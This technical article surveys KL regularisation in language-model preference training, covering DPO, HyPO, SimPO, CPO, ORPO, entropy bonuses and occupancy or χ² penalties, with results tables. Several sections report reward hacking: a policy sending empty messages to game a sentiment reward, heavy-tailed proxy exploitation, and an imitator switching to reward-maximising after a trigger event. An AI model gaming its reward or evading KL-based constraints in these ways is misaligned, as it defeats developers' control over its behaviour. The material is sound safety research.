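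In practice a language model gives every possible response some probability, so its KL stays finite, but the bound that Song and colleagues prove for DPO is still very weak. It limits the shortfall from the best achievable objective to a multiple of C√ε, where C is the largest ratio π(y)/ρ(y) that any policy could reach on any response. If the reference policy produces some response once in a trillion attempts, C is at least a trillion.

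For online RLHF, C needs to cover only the policies within a certain KL of the reference, and this separates it from DPO in theory. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the reverse KL of the optimal policy is at most 2R/β. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same example if its reward were unbounded. They argue that a bound is realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, whereas nothing bounds DPO's implicit reward.

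The RLHF bound is finite but loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it permits 20 nats, and the optimal policy can make a single response up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as under the reference model. The bound also describes the exact optimum, which training with an estimated penalty may not reach.

Moving probability to unrecorded responses can help, because the best response may be missing from the data and a model can sometimes infer its quality from similar responses. Song and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 numbers that determined its reward. They trained on pairs from only the first 50. Both DPO and online training made the recorded preferred responses less likely and the best response, which was unrecorded, more likely. In another test, with 500 unrelated responses, the data gave no information about the unrecorded half, but DPO still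 raised the average probability of those responses, whatever their quality. The DPO loss is safe to the extent that the model generalises well from the recorded pairs, which the loss does not measure.

### Adding the penalty back with fresh samples

Song and colleagues propose a remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds λ times the reverse KL to the DPO loss. HyPO estimates this term from responses that the current policy generates during training, which need no labels. The gradient is correct on average, as it is with k1 in the reward. The near and far policies have equal DPO losses, so any positive λ is enough for the KL term to separate them.

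Song and colleagues trained models from the Pythia family of open research models to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. GPT-4 judged the summaries. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

| Model and method | Win rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

With a λ of only 0.0001, HyPO reduced the KL by 40% on the smaller model and 29% on the larger one, and raised the win rate on both. A weight this small may be enough because the DPO loss is flat in directions that lower the log-probabilities of both recorded responses equally. KL also grew less with HyPO than with DPO when training continued for five passes over the data.

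Even HyPO's lowest KL is more than 0.5 nats per token, so these policies are not close to the reference by ordinary standards. Song and colleagues also note that PPO achieves higher win rates on this task. In a chat experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, HyPO had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 28.4% for DPO. But this version of HyPO also penalized length, so the KL term may not explain the whole gain.

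Training with sampling is much slower than DPO. It took four to five hours for summaries, compared with one to two for DPO, and 18 hours for chat, compared with three.

### Three losses without a reference policy

A reference-free loss omits ρ altogether. Write a(y) for the average log-probability per token of a response, and p(y) for e^(a(y)), the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Three widely used losses are:

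- CPO: −log σ( β log π(w) − β log π(l) ) − log π(w)
- ORPO: −a(w) − λ · log σ( log[ p(w)/(1 − p(w)) ] − log[ p(l)/(1 − p(l)) ] )
- SimPO: −log σ( β · a(w) − β · a(l) − γ )

#### CPO

The pair term in contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) is the DPO loss with a uniform reference policy, whose equal probabilities for w and l cancel. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, justify it by proving that it is an upper bound, up to a constant, on a DPO loss whose reference is an ideal policy that reproduces the distribution of preferred responses exactly. Because the reference is this ideal policy, the proof doesn't bound how far training moves the model from its starting point.

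The other term, −log π(w), stands in for a divergence constraint. Xu and colleagues write the constraint as a small upper limit on the KL from the preferred-response distribution to the trained policy. Because the entropy of the data is fixed, lowering this KL is the same as raising the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The loss replaces the limit with a term of fixed weight, so it does not guarantee that the final KL is within the limit. This is a forward KL, but it is measured from the data rather than from the reference policy.

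#### ORPO

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also has a likelihood term and a pair term, so *RainbowPO* (2024) groups it with CPO. Hong, Lee and Thorne designed it in *ORPO* (2024) to combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training, usually two stages, into one. They had found that fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter model only on preferred responses also made the rejected ones more likely. With ORPO's pair term, the preferred responses still became more likely, but the rejected ones became less likely.

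The pair term compares odds, p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities. If p(w) is 0.6 and p(l) is 0.4, the log-probability ratio is 0.41 but the log-odds ratio is 0.81. The loss therefore flattens at a smaller difference between p(w) and p(l), which Hong and colleagues consider safer when the model is still learning the task. Because p is an average per token, these are not the odds that the model writes the whole response.

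#### SimPO

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO; Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) has no likelihood term. It divides each log-probability by the response's length and adds a target margin γ, the amount by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, removing the margin lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 21.5% to 16.8%, and removing length normalisation instead lowered it to 11.9%. The model trained without length normalisation wrote long, repetitive text.

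### What limits drift once the reference is gone

The near and far policies show which terms penalise a shift to the unrecorded response. The table treats each response as a single token, and lower values are better.

| Term | Near policy | Far policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| SimPO, β = 2 and γ = 1 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| CPO pair term, β = 0.1 | 0.589 | 0.589 |
| ORPO pair term, before multiplying by λ | 0.023 | 0.097 |
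| Likelihood term in CPO and ORPO | 0.211 | 2.408 |
| Reverse KL, before multiplying by HyPO's λ | 0.331 | 1.795 |

The likelihood term differs most between the policies, because the far policy rarely generates the preferred response. The odds-ratio term differs only slightly, and its weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.25 in the main ORPO experiments. The SimPO loss is the same for both policies.

When the responses differ in length, the SimPO loss can even be lower for the far policy. Suppose the preferred response has 20 tokens, the rejected one has 10, and they have the total probabilities from the example. The difference in average log-probability is 0.23 for the near policy and 0.34 for the far one. Lowering both total log-probabilities by the same amount lowers the longer response's average by less, so the difference grows. If the rejected response is longer, the effect reverses. The DPO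 loss is the same for both policies whatever the lengths.

#### Saturation and the margin

SimPO gives a pair less weight in the gradient as the preferred response's average log-probability rises relative to the rejected response's. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weight is 0.73 when the two averages are equal, 0.5 when the preferred response leads by 0.5 nats per token, and 0.05 when it leads by 2 nats per token. This slows training on pairs that the model has already learned, but the weight never reaches zero.

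The difference in log-probability can also be very large over the whole response. For two 200-token responses, a difference of 0.5 nats per token totals 100 nats. If the responses were equally likely at the start, DPO with β = 0.1 would by then have reduced the pair's gradient weight to about 0.00005. A large change in the ratio of two particular responses need not mean a large reverse KL, because any one long response is extremely rare to begin with. But saturation on this pair doesn't limit how much the probabilities of other responses change.

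A larger margin γ delays saturation of the loss, so training pushes the policy further. Meng and colleagues found that raising γ improved the ranking of held-out pairs but lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses. As γ increased, win rates rose at first and then fell.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) suggest that a fixed margin partly replaces the reference policy. In the DPO loss, the reference contributes the term log(ρ(w)/ρ(l)), which acts as a separate margin for each pair. They plotted this term's average over each batch during DPO training and found that it stayed in a narrow range. But batch averages vary much less than the values for individual pairs, so the plot does not show that one margin would suit every pair.

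#### Small steps and few of them

Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's low measured drift to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the robustness of large models. They trained for one pass over the data at learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. Their optimiser, Adam, usually moves each parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so 500 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁶ could move a parameter by about 0.0005.

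This restrains the parameters, not the output distribution, and a setting that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. When Çağatan and Akgün trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, SimPO over-optimised at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with every margin they tried. The log-probabilities of the training responses became extremely low, and larger margins made this worse. DPO is known to work at that rate. SimPO worked well at a lower rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

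#### A likelihood term

Of these restraints, only the likelihood term directly opposes moving probability away from the preferred responses. But it does not keep the policy near the reference. A policy that always writes the preferred response minimises the term, yet in the three-response example that policy's reverse KL from the reference is 0.80 nats, more than twice that of the near policy.

Like forward KL, the term is also insensitive to new responses, such as the one-in-a-million response in the earlier example.

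Hong and colleagues report results that fit this pull towards the data. They sampled five responses to each of 160 prompts and measured how similar the responses to each prompt were. For Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the average similarity was 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. For Llama 2, the averages were 0.90 and 0.89. Responses to different prompts were less similar after ORPO, so the model was not giving the same answer to every prompt.

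### SimPO's measured drift and its cost in mathematics

Meng and colleagues report that SimPO's KL from the starting model was "reasonably small" and that it fell as β increased. But they measured it on preferred responses from a held-out set, and measuring reverse KL requires responses from the trained policy.

The difference can reverse the ranking of the two policies. In the three-response example, the log ratio averaged over preferred responses is 0.59 for the near policy and −1.61 for the far one, so the far policy would look closer to the reference. Computing the exact token-level KL along the recorded responses avoids negative values, but it still omits contexts that only the trained policy reaches. SimPO's low KL is therefore evidence that the model changed little on text like the training data, but much weaker evidence about the text the model now writes.

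The next table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, followed by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The Mistral models have 7 billion parameters and the Llama 3 models have 8 billion. The developers had already given the "instruct" models extensive instruction training, while Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the "base" models themselves before preference training.

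| Method | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4, 28.1 | 17.1, 40.5 | 6.2, 46.3 | 26.0, 68.7 |
| DPO | 15.1, 21.8 | 26.8, 40.3 | 18.2, 38.7 | 40.3, 49.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5, 22.2 | 32.1, 35.3 | 22.0, 31.5 | 44.7, 50.7 |
| CPO | 9.8, 33.1 | 23.8, 38.7 | 10.8, 46.9 | 28.9, 67.4 |
| ORPO | 14.7, 42.2 | 24.5, 36.9 | 12.2, 50.0 | 28.5, 64.6 |

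SimPO had the highest win rate on all four models, but its mathematics scores fell by 5 to 18 points. DPO's scores fell about as much on two models and less on the other two, so having a reference policy in the loss did not prevent the decline. Models trained with CPO and ORPO kept most of their mathematical ability, and sometimes improved it, but gained less in chat.

Meng and colleagues credit the likelihood term for ORPO's result, but RRHF, an older ranking loss that also has a likelihood term, scored only 4.8 on GSM8K with the Mistral base model. They also suggest that the training data, the hyperparameters or a mismatch in prompt format may have contributed to the drops. By contrast, SimPO's scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, changed by less than 1.5 points, and its scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, improved on every model.

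### An entropy bonus in online training

Çağatan and Akgün derive SimPO's pair term by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Their objective is the expected reward plus α times the policy's entropy, and its best policy is proportional to exp(r/α). The steps used to derive DPO then give a loss on α log π(w) − α log π(l). Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that length normalisation and the margin do not follow from this derivation, so both have to be added separately.

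The entropy of a distribution equals a constant minus its KL from the uniform distribution. Dropping the reference policy in this way is therefore equivalent to using a uniform reference, which gives nonsense the same probability as good prose. Suppose the unrecorded probability in the earlier example is spread evenly over 1,000 nonsense responses, under both policies and the reference. The reverse KL is still 0.33 nats for the near policy and 1.79 for the far one, but their entropies are 1.3 and 6.6 nats, so an entropy bonus favours the far policy.

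Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty in online RLHF by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A learned reward model scored each summary. One set of runs subtracted 0.05 times the log ratio to the reference policy from the reward. The other subtracted α times the average log-probability per token, with α from 0.01 to 0.5. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' summaries with reference summaries.

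With the KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the entropy bonus, every model over-optimised at that rate, so Çağatan and Akgün tried lower ones. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably. But the smallest did just as well with α set to zero, so it was stable because of the lower learning rate, not the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised with all six values of α, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, and never did better than before reinforcement learning.

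The KL term and the entropy bonus respond differently when the policy drifts. Suppose a 50-token response has a log-probability of −200 under the policy and −300 under the reference. The KL term subtracts 0.05 × 100 = 5 from its reward. An entropy bonus with α = 0.05 adds 0.05 × 200/50 = 0.2, and it adds more if the response is less likely under the policy. Çağatan and Akgün say the entropy bonus lacks a restoring force. In the entropy runs, the KL between successive policies kept growing, and narrowing PPO's clipping range to 10⁻⁴ did not stop the growth on the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

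They also reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that it penalised variety. The smallest model then trained stably at 10⁻⁶ with two of the six coefficients, and one of them gave win rates close to those with a KL penalty. This suggests the bonus contributed to the earlier collapse. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, no coefficient gave a stable improvement, so neither version of the entropy term is a reliable substitute for a reference policy.

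These results come from one task, with one random seed for each setting. The comparison is also uneven, because only the entropy term is divided by length. For a 50-token summary, even the largest α gives each nat of log-probability a weight of 0.01, one-fifth of the weight in the KL penalty. Many of the entropy runs therefore probably had almost no regularisation. A stronger entropy bonus would probably not help, because it would reward unlikely text more.

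SimPO avoids this problem offline because it trains on fixed responses, so the policy cannot generate a strange new response that scores well and then train on it repeatedly. The trained model can still write responses outside the data, as the far policy shows.

### The case for dropping the reference

Part of the appeal of dropping the reference model is that training takes less time and memory. DPO runs two models on every pair, and Hong and colleagues note that removing the reference halves the number of forward passes. Running time falls by less than half, because most of the computation goes into updating the policy. Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less running time and 10% less memory for SimPO than for an ordinary DPO implementation. They add that DPO could match SimPO's memory use by running the reference model separately. Since the recorded responses never change, one pass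 over the data is enough to compute all the reference probabilities.

The scores are a stronger argument. SimPO had a higher chat win rate than carefully tuned DPO on all four models in the table above, but a lower mathematics score on two of them. A SimPO-trained version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 also ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena in September 2024. That ranking uses votes from users, so the gain was not limited to automated judges.

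The evidence for CPO and ORPO is less clear. Xu and colleagues used CPO to train a 13-billion-parameter translation model that matched or beat GPT-4 on standard tests. However, they had also used two of the three scoring models in the main comparison to choose the preferred translations for training, so part of the gain may be specific to those scorers. Hong and colleagues found that ORPO beat DPO on their larger models, but they could not evaluate the output of one of their DPO baselines. Meng and colleagues tuned their baselines and found that ORPO had a lower chat win rate than DPO on all four models.

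The reference policy is also objectionable in principle, because a weak model may not be worth staying close to. Suppose the reference generates a rejected response 80% of the time and the preferred one 10%. A policy that generates the rejected response 60% of the time and the preferred one 30% has a positive log-ratio gap, so DPO reduces its weight on the pair, even though the policy still generates the worse response twice as often. Meng and colleagues found that, among the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half still had a lower average log-probability for the preferred response.

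The best values of β give this objection some support. Pan and colleagues found that DPO worked best with β = 0.005 on two base models they had fine-tuned themselves, and with 0.05 and 0.01 on the corresponding instruct models, which were much stronger starting points. SimPO also clearly beat DPO on the base models but did slightly worse than DPO on the instruct models. Pan and colleagues suggest another reason for the SimPO results: the preferred and rejected responses differed less in length in the instruct models' data, which left less for SimPO's length normalisation to correct.

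Pre-DPO keeps a reference model but chooses a better one. It first trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then uses that model as the reference when training the initial model with DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B base | Llama 3.2 3B instruct | Qwen2.5 7B base | Qwen2.5 7B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10.5 | 36.3 | 24.8 | 52.2 |
| SimPO | 13.1 | 33.8 | 34.7 | 51.7 |
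| Pre-DPO, DPO reference | 12.5 | 39.3 | 27.4 | 53.3 |
| Pre-DPO, SimPO reference | 18.1 | 35.0 | 37.2 | 54.6 |

Each version of Pre-DPO beat the method that produced its reference on all four models. Two passes of ordinary DPO reached 11.0% and 35.2% on the Llama models, while Pre-DPO with a DPO reference reached 12.5% and 39.3%, so extra computation does not explain the gain.

Pre-DPO also weakens the constraint toward the initial model. At the ideal optimum, its two rounds tilt the initial policy twice, as repeated resets of the reference do. Both rounds used β = 0.05 on the Llama instruct model, which at that optimum is equivalent to a single round at 0.025. The weaker constraint is probably not the main source of the gain, because Pan and colleagues also tried ordinary DPO at 0.01 and 0.005 and found 0.05 better. The new reference also changes which pairs receive the most weight, and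 that seems to matter more. Pan and colleagues show that a different reference can improve chat scores, but they do not report any KL to measure how far the resulting policies moved from the initial model.

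## What an exactly enforced KL limit would still permit

Even if a developer could compute the sequence-level reverse KL exactly and hold it below any chosen limit, the policy could still change in harmful ways. KL depends only on how often the policy gives each response compared with the reference policy, not on what the response does.

### The price of a rare behaviour

Take any behaviour that the reference policy shows with probability p, such as insulting the user. The cheapest way to raise its probability to q is to multiply the probabilities of all insulting responses by one factor and those of all other responses by another. The reverse KL is then

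q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ),

and by the data-processing inequality, no policy that insults users with probability q can have a lower one. The table gives this minimum in nats.

| Probability under the reference policy | Raised to 1% | To 10% | To 50% | To certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| One in a million | 0.082 | 1.06 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
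| One in a billion | 0.15 | 1.75 | 9.7 | 20.7 |

Raising the probability of a behaviour from one in a million to 1% requires a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. In a service that answers a million prompts a day, this would increase such responses from about one a day to 10,000. Ziegler and colleagues allowed a KL divergence of 10 nats on one writing task, which is enough to raise the probability of the same behaviour to 76%.

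Making the behaviour rarer under the reference policy gives little extra protection. If the reference policy shows it once in a billion responses instead of once in a million, raising it to 1% of responses takes only 0.07 nats more divergence. A very tight limit of 0.001 nats would keep the one-in-a-million behaviour to at most about 0.02% of responses. But by Pinsker's inequality, the same limit stops the probability of any behaviour, good or bad, from changing by more than 2.2 percentage points, so the policy could learn very little.

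Limiting total variation instead of KL would be worse. A total-variation limit of 0.01 lets the trained policy give a response up to 1% of the time even if the reference policy never gives it. A finite KL rules that response out, though the DPO loss alone does not guarantee that the KL is finite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the best policy under a total-variation limit raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even when the reference policy is completely trustworthy. If maximising the reward is harmful, every increase therefore favours a harmful action.

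### Averages over prompts and conversations

Training usually limits the average KL over prompts. If the policy's KL from the reference policy is 5 nats on 1% of prompts and zero on the rest, the average is 0.05 nats. On that 1%, 5 nats is enough for the policy to always give a response that the reference policy gives once in 148 attempts. If a phrase appears in one prompt in 10,000, always answering those prompts with a response that the reference policy gives once in a million attempts adds only 0.0014 nats to the average.

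Even when the average KL is low, the penalty applies in full on each prompt. With β = 0.1, a divergence of 5 nats on a prompt incurs a penalty of 0.5 units of reward on that prompt, however rare the prompt is. The optimal policy therefore moves far only where doing so raises the proxy reward by more than the penalty. Unfortunately, that includes the prompts on which the reward model most overrates some response.

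A policy can also concentrate its KL at the start of a conversation. Cohen and colleagues trained a policy whose architecture kept the KL for a whole episode within a fixed budget, which enforced the intended limit exactly. The policy wrote the teacher's lines in a 256-token chat between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score of how positive the student's replies were.

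With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to send empty messages. The student often replied with empty messages too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Because empty exchanges are short, many fit into one episode. The first few empty messages used most of the budget. After that, the reference model also predicted empty messages, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the policy did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the reference model's transcripts to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

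Cohen and colleagues then lengthened the episodes without changing the budgets, which lowered the average KL per token. Empty lines were about as frequent as before under the 10-nat budget and more frequent under the 20-nat budget. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL. The total is a better measure than the per-token average, but the policy in this experiment still learned a useless behaviour with its total KL exactly limited.

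### When reward errors have heavy tails

Because KL doesn't depend on what a response does, a policy can also exploit rare responses with very high proxy rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. Its results depend on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a.

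They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any positive ε, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL below ε. To construct it, choose a high threshold t and scale up all the responses that score above t until their total probability is c/t. These responses raise the average reward by roughly c or more. If the reference policy exceeds t with probability p, the KL is at most about

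(c/t) · log(1/p).

With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so this cost shrinks to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose p is t⁻³ and c is 10. With t = 1,000, the policy gives the extreme responses 1% of the time, compared with once in a billion attempts for the reference policy, and the KL is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the policy gives them 0.001% of the time and the KL is 0.0003 nats. The average proxy reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. If the true utility is light-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially, its average hardly changes, because nearly all responses still follow the reference policy.

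Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is light-tailed, a limit on KL also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL does. For example, suppose the reference model's responses score above t with probability e⁻ᵗ. A trained model that scores above 1,000 on 1% of its responses then requires a KL divergence of at least 9.9 nats, compared with 0.15 if that probability is t⁻³.

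The formula for the optimal policy also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Its normalising constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, which is then infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty. This is an idealisation, because a model with a limited response length has finitely many responses and therefore a highest reward. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range.

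#### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normally distributed, as did the Pythia-based model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

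Random samples give little information about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token strings that Starling would score highly. A policy that gave the best string 1% of the time and otherwise copied the Llama model would have a KL of 13.35 nats, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.026. The string was too improbable and its reward too low for the strategy in the theorem to work. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and both tests measured the reward rather than its error.

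A KL limit can be unsafe even when utility and error are both light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise true utility without limit if utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound. In practice, though, utility and error are probably not independent. Suppose true utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses whose utility lies between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of utility, yet the responses with the highest proxy rewards are mediocre ones with large errors, and their average utility approaches zero.

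A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed case, and developers often clip rewards anyway. But clipping can introduce another error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading agent whose reward treated all large losses alike would have no reason to avoid a catastrophic one. The theorem shows only that bad policies with low KL exist. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the KL.

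### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

When a policy acts in an environment, small changes in its actions can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example in which a policy decides how much insulin to give simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy trained on this reward tends to give slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy, so their action distributions are close. But the shortfall accumulates, and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

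In a smaller example, an agent starts in a good state and moves to a bad one with probability 1% at each step, with no way back. With a discount factor of 0.99, it spends about half of its discounted time in each state. If training raises the probability of leaving to 2%, the good state's share falls to about a third, although the KL between the action distributions in that state is only 0.004 nats. If the probability instead rises from 0.1% to 0.2% and the discount factor is 0.999, the share falls by about the same amount, but the KL is about a tenth as large.

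Laidlaw and colleagues use a version of this example to prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. They propose comparing occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair.

Summing the action KL over an episode, instead of averaging it, gives about 0.13 nats in both versions of the example. By the data-processing inequality, this discounted sum is at least the KL between occupancy measures. It can be much larger because it also counts differences between actions that lead to the same states, just as path KL in diffusion models counts differences between routes to the same image.

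Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the summed action KL and the occupancy KL are equal for a language model that writes a single response, because each sequence of tokens leads to its own state. The two can differ once the model uses tools or holds a conversation, because its environment then responds in ways the model does not control.

#### Replacing KL with χ²

Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL with the χ² divergence. This divergence divides the new policy's probability by the reference policy's, averages that ratio over the new policy, and subtracts 1. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so χ² is far more sensitive to behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows. Their penalty uses the square root of χ², which the table compares with KL.

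| Change | KL | √χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses at 50% each become 90% and 10% | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| One-in-a-million behaviour rises to 1% | 0.08 | 10 |
| One-in-a-million behaviour becomes certain | 13.8 | 1,000 |

Raising the rare behaviour to 1% produces less than a quarter as much KL as the ordinary change in the first row, but more than 12 times as much √χ². A χ² limit also rules out the strategy in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whenever the reward has a finite variance, because the average reward then cannot rise by more than the reward's standard deviation times √χ². In the t⁻³ example, moving the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cuts KL from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises √χ² from about 316 to 10,000.

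The case for χ² rests on a theorem about proxies that correlate with the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the two over the reference policy's states and actions, and measure each reward in standard deviations under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ² ).

Suppose the reference policy draws equally from two groups of responses, which the proxy scores at +1 and −1. The trained policy draws 90% of its responses from the first group and keeps the proportions within each group unchanged. The proxy gain and √χ² are then both 0.8, and with r = 0.8 the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.4.

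*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a tighter guarantee from the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Its penalty replaces √χ² with √(χ² − g²), where g is the proxy gain, which removes the part of the divergence that the proxy gain accounts for. In the example, this reduces the penalty to zero and raises the guaranteed gain to 0.64. Across five environments, policies trained with the new penalty had better worst-case returns than those trained with the original.

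Both guarantees apply only to states the reference policy visits. Liu and colleagues note that correlation over that policy's behaviour does not constrain the true reward in any other state, so the outcome there can be arbitrarily bad.

#### Results with occupancy penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues call their method ORPO, for occupancy-regularised policy optimisation. It is unrelated to the odds-ratio preference loss of the same name. Nobody can compute the occupancy ratio directly, so the method estimates it from the output of a second network trained to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, which means that the penalty used in practice is again a surrogate.

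The next table gives the median true reward across five random seeds, where higher is better. The glucose and traffic figures are in thousands. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing in a spot from which all the tomatoes appear watered. In the chat task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for true reward.

| Training | Glucose | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Gridworld | Chat |
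|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Action KL | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Action χ² | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Occupancy KL | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | 6.86 | – |
| Occupancy χ² | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 | – |
| True reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | 8.54 | – |

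Occupancy penalties did better than action penalties in all four environments where the two differ. On the glucose task, neither action penalty improved on the reference policy, while both occupancy penalties recovered most of the gain available from training on the true reward. Replacing KL with χ² mattered less, except in the gridworld. On the chat task, the advantage of χ² was smaller than the variation between seeds under KL.

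These results use each method's best penalty weight, and finding that weight requires the true reward, which developers normally don't have. The weight suggested by the theorem depends on the correlation r, which is also unknown unless someone can measure the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

### When no penalty weight works

In some environments, no KL penalty weight makes a policy that does the task well score highest. Suppose the observed reward is 10 for the reference policy, 12 for a policy that does the task well and 20 for one that hacks the reward. Suppose also that the good policy's divergence from the reference is 1 and the hacking policy's is 2. After the penalty, the good policy scores higher than the reference only if the weight is below 2, but higher than the hacking policy only if the weight is above 8.

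Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for this problem in four gridworlds. In each, they used a safe policy that had stopped learning as the reference, trained a second policy on the observed reward, which it hacked, and trained a third on the true reward. They then checked whether the third policy would score above the other two under any penalty weight. They tested two ways of turning the learned values into a policy, each with KL and √χ² between occupancy measures, for a total of 16 combinations across the four gridworlds, with ten seeds each.

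No seed had a suitable weight in nine of the 16 combinations, and all ten seeds had one in only two. The two divergences gave broadly similar results, so the greater sensitivity of χ² to rare behaviour did not solve the problem. This is probably because learning the task properly also took the policy far from the reference, and a large improvement can produce the same divergence as a large deterioration.

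One of the four gridworlds was a version of the tomato task, on which Laidlaw and colleagues report a clear success. The two results are compatible. Opryshko and colleagues compared three finished policies but did not train any with the penalty. Such training might find a fourth policy that is better than the reference but worse than the best one. The two studies also used different reference policies. The test therefore shows that an occupancy penalty often cannot select the best policy, but it does not show that the penalty cannot help.

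### The reference policy as the standard

A KL limit is only as good as its reference policy. For a language model, that policy is usually an imitation of human writing, and staying close to it does not guarantee staying close to the humans. Suppose people never do some harmful thing, but a model trained on their text does it once in 1,000 attempts. The KL from the people to the model is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training measure. A policy identical to the model satisfies any KL limit, because its KL from the model is zero, but its KL from the people is infinite.

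Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal imitator that gives weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on shorter ones. One such explanation is that people behave normally until some event E occurs and then maximise the reward. Data from before E cannot distinguish this from the explanation that people always behave normally, because both make the same predictions until then. Once E occurs, the policy can switch to maximising the reward. The resulting KL divergence is at most about 0.69 nats for each bit of extra program needed to describe the switch, and it does not increase however long the policy then continues.

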